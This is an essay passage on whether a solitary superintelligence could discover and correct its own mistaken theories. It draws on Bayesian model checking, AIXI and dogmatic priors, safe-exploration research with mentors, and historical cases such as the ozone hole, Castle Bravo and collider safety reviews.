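There is a simpler way to find the mistake. A fair coin should give about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

If the coin were fair, 550 heads would be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected 500, and a gap that large in either direction happens by chance about once in 600 sets of 1,000 tosses. The 70% hypothesis fits even worse, since 550 is more than ten standard deviations below the 700 heads it predicts. The agent can work out that both hypotheses fit badly without having thought of 55%.

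| Tosses | Heads | Odds for 50% against 70% | Standard deviations from a fair coin | Chance of a fair coin doing this or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 88 to 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 550 | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | 3.2 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ to 1 | 10 | practically zero |

As the tosses add up, the agent becomes surer that the coin is fair, even though the evidence against this also grows. If it never does the second calculation, it will see only its growing confidence.

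In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommend checks of this kind, in which a Bayesian fits a model, works out what data it would produce, and looks for ways in which the real data differ. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) describes this as a Bayesian version of Popper's advice to try to refute one's theories, and adds that Gelman considers the philosophy behind it underdeveloped. The approach is attractive for a singleton because a model can fail the check without a rival agent or even a rival theory. Once its model had failed the check, the agent could allow for every value between 0 and 100%, and would then estimate about 55%, give or take 1.6 points.

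But somebody has to choose what to check. Suppose another coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. In 1,000 tosses it gives exactly 500 heads, so it passes a check on the number of heads. The pattern shows up when the agent counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same result. A fair coin would give about 500 runs, and this one gives 1,000, which is more than 31 standard deviations too many. That is overwhelming evidence of a pattern, but the agent will find it only if it thinks to look at the order.

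Now suppose the coin keeps giving two heads, then two tails. It gives 500 heads and 500 runs, so it passes both tests. It fails if the agent compares each toss with the one two places earlier, because the two always differ. Somebody could design a third coin to pass that test too.

A program that tries to compress the record would catch all the coins so far, because a short description can reproduce a repeating pattern. It probably wouldn't catch a coin that followed the binary digits of pi, which pass the usual tests of randomness even though a short program can generate them all.

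In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how an agent could avoid leaving out such possibilities. It would consider every program that might have produced the data, and halve a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length. If any program did produce the data, the agent's predictions would eventually become very good. No computer can do this exactly, because that would require determining which programs run forever. A practical version has to drop programs that are too long or too slow, and a singleton using it could not be sure that it hadn't dropped the right program.

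### Facts that need a second theory

Feyerabend's main example of a test that needs a rival theory was Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water.

The jiggling never stops, so if the water's heat drives it, heat is constantly turning into motion in a glass of water at a uniform temperature. Most nineteenth-century physicists understood the second law of thermodynamics to rule this out. So Brown had seen a counterexample to this version of the law decades before physicists adopted it.

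Feyerabend argued that nobody could have established this by measuring the particle and the water directly. That would have required comparing the work done by one particle with the heat lost by the water around it. Those amounts are far too small to measure, and any thermometer sensitive enough would itself be jiggling.

In 1905 Einstein approached the problem with a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules. He calculated that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically drift about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in a second but only about 6 thousandths in a minute, because the distance grows with the square root of the time. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure the particle's speed, but it changes direction too often for a microscope to follow. Einstein's theory predicted how far the particle would get from its starting point, which they could measure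 instead. Perrin did so, and his results agreed with the theory.

The case is a little less clear-cut than Feyerabend presented it. In 1888 the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy had already suggested that Brownian motion conflicted with the second law. But Gouy also believed in molecules, so his suspicion does little to show that a physicist without the rival theory would have noticed the conflict.

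Feyerabend's example requires a second theory, but one theorist could hold both. Einstein knew thermodynamics as well as its defenders did, so he didn't need one of them to argue with. In 1890 the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin recommended that scientists work with several hypotheses at once, because they tend to develop a parental affection for the first one they think of. A singleton could do this with millions of theories and a programme for finding measurements for which they predict different results, but it would still be limited to the theories it could produce.

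### The low ozone readings

The popular story about NASA and the Antarctic ozone hole is oversimplified and a little unfair to NASA. In that story, a NASA computer threw away the evidence of the hole because the numbers looked impossible.

The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the unit for measuring the ozone overhead, but it did not delete them. A normal reading is about 300. In 1984 NASA's scientists noticed a large cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared them with ground measurements from the South Pole, which mistakenly showed about 300 units and so seemed to confirm that the satellite was wrong. The team still worked out that the low readings were probably real, and submitted a summary for a conference in 1985.

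Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published first, in *Nature* in May 1985. They had been cautious too. Their readings at Halley Bay had been falling for years, and they had suspected their ageing instrument until a newer one gave similar results.

Neither team had the right explanation. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, but their models predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades. The models left out reactions on the surfaces of the icy clouds that form in the very cold Antarctic winter. These reactions turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone when the sun returns. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed them in 1986. Other scientists blamed the winds or the solar cycle, but in 1987 research aircraft found high levels of reactive chlorine just where the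 ozone was disappearing.

If a singleton had started cooling the planet with sulphate particles in 1980, it would have destroyed ozone without expecting to. The particles provide surfaces for reactions that help chlorine destroy ozone, and no model at the time would have predicted this. Instruments could have detected the loss, but to explain it, the singleton would have had to think of chemistry on the surface of a particle, when its models dealt with gases. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb also left out a reaction, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they expected.

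### Perfect predictions from the wrong laws

The ozone models failed visibly, but a learning system can predict extremely well without finding the laws that produced its data. There may then be no failure to prompt it to search for those laws.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data.

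The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The researchers gave the network some examples of the true forces and trained it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. Next they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five samples, and used a program that searches for a formula to describe its answers. The program found five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass, and the distance didn't appear. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, speeds and positions, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

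They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned as much about the board as their task required.

This is a problem for the argument that a false belief will lead to false predictions. The transformer had no theory of gravity that its predictions could refute, and its training didn't penalize it for lacking one. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that a system that predicts without stating a theory can't go through a crisis in which somebody discovers that its basic ideas are wrong, so its designers can only retrain it.

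The experiment has obvious limits, since the network was small, couldn't run experiments, and hadn't been asked to find a simple law. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and others in which a different network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built in his laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) returns to the transformer's failure and examines how built-in assumptions guide what such a network learns. A superintelligence could presumably build in many different assumptions and see which worked, but the designers of Lemos's network already knew which ones to try.

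### Models that have read only old books

One way to test whether an AI can think of a new theory is to hide one we already know from it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

A modern model can't simply pretend it is 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling it to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. So researchers have begun to train models from scratch on old texts.

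Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?") that the results so far are mostly failures. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it couldn't develop the idea, and it usually just imitated the style of old physics books.

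In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, talkie, which they trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computing machines, but they don't claim that talkie has done so. No programming language existed in 1930, but they found that models trained on these old texts could write very simple computer programs after seeing a few examples. One model worked out that it could decode a cipher by making a small change to the program that encoded it, replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

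Even a real success would be hard to recognise, because newer facts slip into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, has picked up facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Correct answers about events after a model's cutoff probably mean that later text got into its training data. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) instead tests current models in invented worlds whose laws of physics can't have leaked from a textbook.

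These old-text models are much weaker than the best current ones, so their failures are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues more generally in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can find patterns and derive consequences, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations, which Peirce called abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that he uses general relativity as his example because learning systems usually improve by correcting errors, and in 1911 Newton's theory had almost none to correct. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and Zahavy expects that an AI would have attributed it to an unseen planet, as Le Verrier did.

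But Einstein had another reason to doubt Newton. His own theory of 1905 implied that no influence could travel faster than light, while Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance. The two theories contradicted each other regardless of what astronomers observed. A lone superintelligence could look for such contradictions among its own beliefs, and might be far better at finding them than we are.

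There is also some evidence against Zahavy from mathematics. Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI overturned a conjecture Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the planetary orbits study, called this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than just searching by brute force. The AI also combined ideas that were already in the literature. Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They give examples from AI of the first two, but put a question mark next to the third.

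### Would rivals think of more?

Suppose that each mind has a 10% chance of thinking of the right explanation. If ten minds search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten think alike, the chance is still 10%. Rival AIs with the same training would probably be somewhere in between, and the errors that today's models share suggest they might not be close to independent. Levine and colleagues point out that modern language models are all closely related, because their developers trained them directly or indirectly on the web. An idea that is hard to reach from web data will be hard for all of them to reach.

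Levine and colleagues also think that training on different sources might produce very different models. A singleton could do this on purpose, training one model on medieval philosophy, another on raw telescope data without any human theories, and a third in a simulated world with other laws of physics. These models could be useful without any military or political power. Ten of them might produce far more explanations than ten competing superintelligences all trained on the same internet data.

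Some systems already discover things no human had considered. Silver and Sutton mention AlphaZero, a program whose new strategies for chess and Go changed how people play. But the rules of chess determine every possible game in advance, while a scientist has no complete list of possible explanations.

Rivals may be more useful for keeping an idea alive than for coming up with it. Shalyt and colleagues say that a major discovery can depend on sticking with a risky hypothesis long enough to test it. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, most geologists rejected the idea. A few kept working on it, and surveys of the sea floor convinced the rest in the 1960s. A singleton might have thought of continental drift much earlier than Wegener, but it alone would have decided whether anyone spent the next 50 years on it. In 1912 it would have had a good argument for stopping,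 since the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents.

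## Why an agent may never run the test that would correct it

A singleton could have given up on continental drift in 1912 without being stubborn. Surveying the sea floor takes a lot of resources, and an agent that thinks a theory is almost certainly false expects little benefit from testing it. But without a test, it will probably go on thinking the theory is false. Experiment can correct only the beliefs that an agent chooses to test, and even a perfectly rational agent leaves many untested.

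### What a test is worth

A test is worth running if the agent expects to gain more from better later decisions than it loses by running it. Suppose the singleton grows a crop that yields 0.6 per period and could plant a new one that nobody has tried. With probability *e* the new crop yields 0.9 every period, and otherwise it yields nothing. Planting it once will show which. The singleton values a harvest next period at 0.99 of the same harvest now, and discounts each later period in the same way. A steady 0.6 is therefore worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60, and a steady 0.9 is worth 90.

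If the new crop works, the singleton gains 30. If it fails and the singleton can go back to the old crop, it loses only one period's income, 0.6. The trial is worthwhile when

30*e* > 0.6(1 − *e*)

which means when *e* is above about 2%. Now suppose that a failed planting spreads a blight that kills the old crop too. A failure then costs the whole 60, so the condition becomes

30*e* > 60(1 − *e*)

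and *e* has to be above 67%.

If *e* is 50%, the singleton plants the new crop when it can go back and refuses when it can't. If it refuses a crop that would have worked, it loses a third of what it could have had. It never finds out, because harvests of the old crop contain no information about the new one, so its estimate stays at 50%. The refusal was still sensible, since the gamble would have lost 15 on average.

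A more patient agent is more willing to experiment, but only if it can undo a failure.

| Value of next period's payoff | Tries above this probability if it can go back | Tries above this probability if failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 67% |

The singleton can sometimes avoid the problem by trying the crop on part of its land. If it plants 1% of the land and the blight stays there, a failure loses 1% of 60, which is 0.6 again, while a success still gains almost 30. The required probability falls back to about 2%. The singleton doesn't need a rival to run this trial, though the people who live on that land might object.

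In a divided world, a ruler who thinks the crop has a 70% chance of working might plant it anyway, and neighbours who put the chance at 50% can watch what happens. Rivals are useful in this way even if they never criticise anybody. But if the blight would cross every border, the most optimistic ruler takes the risk for everyone. Some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb might be a trial of this sort.

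Agents can also stop testing too early when nothing dangerous is involved. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per period after that, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. It values a reward in the next period at 0.9 times the same reward now.

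At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.59 per period. But if it tries again in period 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never produce a payoff. Trying once more would then give it an expected payoff of at most 0.46 per period, which is less than 0.5, so it never does. If the action starts producing a payoff in period 150, the agent won't find out. A singleton might similarly give up on a crop that fails today but would grow well after a century of cooling.

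### An agent that considers every computable world

These agents consider the right hypothesis and still don't find out that it is true. The clearest demonstration comes from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to an agent that acts. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, updates those probabilities after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful as a limiting case because in a computable world its hypotheses always include the true one.

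Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can nevertheless remain wrong because it never takes the action that would correct it. It learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not those of other actions. What it learns therefore depends on its actions, which depend on its prior.

A computable policy is any rule a program could follow for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Leike and Hutter proved that for every such policy and any positive number ε, however small, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward is above ε, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. They call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives every computable environment some probability.

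They construct it by starting with an ordinary prior over all computable environments and adding a special environment they call ν. In ν, everything happens just as the ordinary prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy. After that, the reward is 0 forever. They give ν a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, so the agent's probability for ν is

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

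While the agent obeys the policy, ν and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change this probability. Departing would earn 0 in ν and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, and obeying is worth more than ε, so the agent obeys.

If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from its current policy leads to permanent ruin. It will stick with a policy that earns 0.02 even if another would earn 1. A singleton with a prior like this might release sulphur dioxide every year because it was convinced that stopping would be fatal. Surviving each year would not be evidence for or against that belief, since the singleton would expect to survive as long as it continued the releases.

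A sensible designer would not choose this prior, and Leike and Hutter describe such choices as unlucky or adversarial, but they also note that nobody has found a natural way to choose a prior over all computable environments. The choice matters much less for an agent that only makes predictions. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the programming language behind the prior changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent that chooses its own experiments may never collect the evidence that would outweigh a bad prior, whereas an astronomer who observes whatever appears in the sky can reasonably hope to.

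Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position, even if its earlier mistakes put it in a bad one. In *AIXIJS* (2016), Aslanides attributes AIXI's failure to insufficient exploration.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of AIXI that treats itself as part of the world and predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its predictions become accurate if the true world is among its hypotheses, but accurate predictions about what it will do and see don't give it a reason to try something else.

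### When every mistake can be undone

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then picks again. The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps picking it and learns how well the best policy for it works. If the agent picks a false environment in which another policy would do better, it tries that policy and finds that it does not do better.

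Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. The argument for experiment is strongest in environments that allow recovery, because a singleton that explores enough there can correct, without help, its errors about which actions bring reward.

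An agent may not explore even in a world without traps, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior would still avoid an imaginary hell. Without further assumptions about the prior, Leike and Hutter can't guarantee that AIXI succeeds even in simple problems where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Curiosity can also go wrong in less dramatic ways. Aslanides tested several agents in simulated mazes. In a maze with a source of random noise, two agents designed to look for observations they found hard to predict stopped exploring and watched the noise. Another agent, which looked for observations that would change its beliefs, explored normally. An agent using Thompson sampling tended to commit to unhelpful plans, so in 50 runs in a maze with one source of reward, it never found the reward in the first 50 steps.

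### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that exploring enough to be sure of eventual success is dangerous. They consider an agent whose expected future reward is certain to approach the best available from its current position, in every environment with computable probabilities. They assume that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning a course of action that eventually brings nearly the highest possible reward forever.

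Under those assumptions, any event will either happen to the agent or become inaccessible to it. So the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They compare it to the situation of a patient in a mental hospital whose pens are taken away, since a person who can't reach anything dangerous can't do much at all.

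The proof starts from something the agent has tried only a limited number of times, such as jumping off a cliff. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with a world in which one more jump would bring the highest reward forever. That world is strange but computable, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. An agent that never jumped again would break the guarantee in that world, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, the agent can't survive forever. With a 0.1% risk per attempt, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

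One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and would never know.

A singleton can avoid disaster by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking. So a singleton that wants to survive in a dangerous world has to accept that some of its false beliefs may be permanent. The theorem concerns an unlimited future and gives no estimate of how soon disaster would come. But Cohen and colleagues note that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time behave this way, whether or not there is a heaven to reach.

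### Asking before a risky step

An agent can learn about a danger without facing it by asking someone who already knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks what the mentor would do and does that. A catastrophe is any mistake that nobody can repair. The agent never sees how risky its actions were, and its goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor would.

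They first show that if the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions as their number grows, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, with the safe action in each unrelated to the safe action in the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes enough of them that a catastrophe is nearly certain.

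The agent can do better if the mentor's rule is simple enough to learn and belongs to a known family of rules. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations, and the agent must be able to tell how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm follows its best guess in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. Over *T* decisions, with *n* numbers needed to describe a situation, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's grows no faster than

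*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) × log *T*

The exponent is negative, so the total extra risk, not just the average per decision, approaches zero as *T* grows. The number of questions grows no faster than *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)) × log *T*, so the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

This early work deals only with safety, and an agent can sometimes stay safe by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward. Its agent eventually earns almost as much per step as its mentor, even though some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the world after a mistake. The agent also needs to ask fewer questions. The table roughly estimates how many questions each bound allows in a million decisions. The estimates leave out constants and logarithms, so only their overall pattern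 is meaningful.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

A planet's climate takes far more than ten numbers to describe. Even with ten, halving the 2024 bound on the extra risk would take about two million times as many decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their newer bounds barely improve on constant questioning when a situation takes many numbers to describe. They also acknowledge that their algorithm requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet. They suggest that an agent with existing data to learn from might need to ask far fewer questions.

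### Could a singleton have a mentor?

The mentor has to know an action that is almost always safe in the situations the agent asks about. It doesn't have to know the best action or be more intelligent than the agent. Farmers could do this for a singleton that was new to farming. This remedy requires another mind, but that mind doesn't have to be a rival, because it needs no power to overrule the singleton.

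A mentor can help an agent avoid dangers that the mentor can't recognise. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They note that a human mentor might avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar.

A singleton that has read everything people have written may already know what most human mentors would advise. It most needs help with things nobody has done. No farmer or climate scientist, for example, has lived through decades of artificial cooling. Copies of the singleton would know no more than it does. A rival that had already cooled another planet would make a better mentor, though it might have reasons to lie. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better to avoid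 that use.

### Learning with nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies the case closest to the singleton's. The agent has no mentor, but it can always decline to act, which earns exactly 0 and teaches it nothing. If it acts, it follows a policy known to work in familiar situations, and it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. Acting has similar results in similar situations.

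If the agent always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, its expected loss can be infinite. But caution doesn't help if every situation is far from anything familiar. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 such decisions and can't tell which of two worlds it is in. Each time it acts, it earns 1 in the good world or loses 999 in the bad one. It therefore risks losing at least 999 if it ever acts and missing out on 1,000 if it never does, and it can't learn which world it is in without acting.

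The outlook is better if some situations are familiar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and stops acting in any part of it where evidence shows that acting does harm. It makes the region larger when it expects to face more decisions, because it can then tolerate larger mistakes. If situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, its average loss per decision, compared with always making the right choice, approaches zero. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows, much as it does with a mentor.

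A singleton could treat its cooling programme this way, starting with a few kilograms of aerosol and increasing the dose only while the results stayed acceptable. This would work if a slightly larger dose always had only a slightly different effect. It could fail if the monsoon weakened abruptly at some dose, because the last safe trial might give no warning. The method also requires that the singleton can safely decline to try a larger dose. On a warming planet that may not be possible, because the climate will keep changing while it waits.

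## Experiments whose failure would destroy the experimenter

If an aerosol dose weakened the monsoon, people would survive to measure the change in rainfall, but a worse mistake might leave nobody alive to study its effects. In 2008 a reader of Yudkowsky's post "What I Think, If Not Why" commented that it is especially hard for a singleton to learn what would destroy it.

The reader's example was the inborn fear of snakes. Primates that investigated snakes as casually as twigs would mostly have died, so the survivors' descendants are wary from birth. An animal in a group can also learn by seeing what kills the others, but a singleton has no others like it to watch. The reader argued that if all its data come from safe conditions, it can't work out which step is fatal, even with more computing power or perfect reasoning.

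The reader gave three examples. A singleton might run a physics experiment to test a theory it doesn't trust in those conditions, while relying on the same theory to judge that the experiment is safe. It might redesign its own mind and never recover, perhaps because the change made it ineffectual without any obvious breakdown. Or it might rebuild itself physically on a large scale and set off deadly feedback, similar to the feedback that makes a bridge sway.

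London's Millennium Bridge is a harmless example of the last problem. When it opened in 2000 it began to sway, and people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Engineers later tested a section of it with growing numbers of walkers. It swayed very little until there were about 160, so a trial with 100 would not have revealed the fault.

A singleton could avoid some of these dangers by putting something other than itself at risk. It could redesign a copy of itself on a sealed computer and keep the original running, which would work if it could tell a damaged copy from an improved one. It could run a dangerous physics experiment near another star. But neither precaution would protect it from a disaster that spread everywhere.

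### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that during the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. A bomb makes the air around it extremely hot, and nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air faster than the heat escaped, the reaction could spread around the world.

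The physicists had to rely on calculation. They couldn't test a small amount of air and then scale up, because the question was whether a reaction would stay small. The best-known version of the calculation is in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. Its reasoning may therefore differ from what the physicists relied on at the time of the test.

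Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his co-authors used the most dangerous values they thought possible. They assumed, for instance, that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, mainly because fast electrons radiate energy away. The margin was smallest above a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

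They still allowed a remote chance that the air could burn in some "less simple mode" than the one they had analysed, and recommended further work. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a spreading nuclear explosion in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

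In a 1959 interview Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any calculation could have produced such a number. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". If Compton meant the limit he gave, he was prepared to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives from a world population of some 2.3 billion, not counting people not yet born.

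### The reaction left out of Castle Bravo

Later bomb designers made the kind of mistake that Konopinski and his co-authors had been careful not to rule out. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, a United States hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the designers' best guess as 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7.

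The Castle Bravo bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the share of lithium-6 in the lithium, the form the designers counted on, at 40%. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they treated as inert. But the explosion's fastest neutrons split lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, irradiating islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

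Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo to show that a good theory can still lead to a bad model. The physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough and knew the stakes were high, but they left one reaction out of their model. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction. An error that large in the atmosphere calculation would have exceeded the margin of 1.6, although only at temperatures no bomb could reach.

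Bravo showed its designers that their belief about lithium was wrong. Later that month they exploded a bomb whose lithium was more than 90% lithium-7, and it yielded 11 megatons. Bravo harmed other people, but the designers survived to read the instruments, so experiment corrected them within weeks.

### Experiments that nature has already run

An agent can sometimes find out what a dangerous experiment would do by looking for a place where the same thing has already happened. Physicists did this for two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN.

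Some people feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. The most extreme possibility was vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space, which would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

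Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated how many had struck the Earth with at least the LHC's collision energy. They multiplied the number arriving per square centimetre each second by the Earth's area in square centimetres and its age in seconds:

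5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC was due to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its whole programme. Natural collisions on the Earth alone had therefore matched more than 100,000 LHC programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the estimate was 10³¹ programmes.

Ellis and colleagues discuss a gap in the comparison. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so what they create can be slow enough to stay in the Earth. To fill the gap, the physicists turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole with no electric charge. They found that any black hole that could quickly consume the Earth would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers can still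 see them.

RHIC was harder to assess because it collides gold nuclei. Cosmic rays contain plenty of iron, and the safety reviewers thought iron was nearly as good as gold for judging the risk, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that gold nuclei are more than three times as heavy. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also suggested that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Such strangelets could destroy the Earth if RHIC made them, while nearly all those made in space would decay before they did anything astronomers could observe. Kent stressed that these gaps did not affect the separate theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets don't exist.

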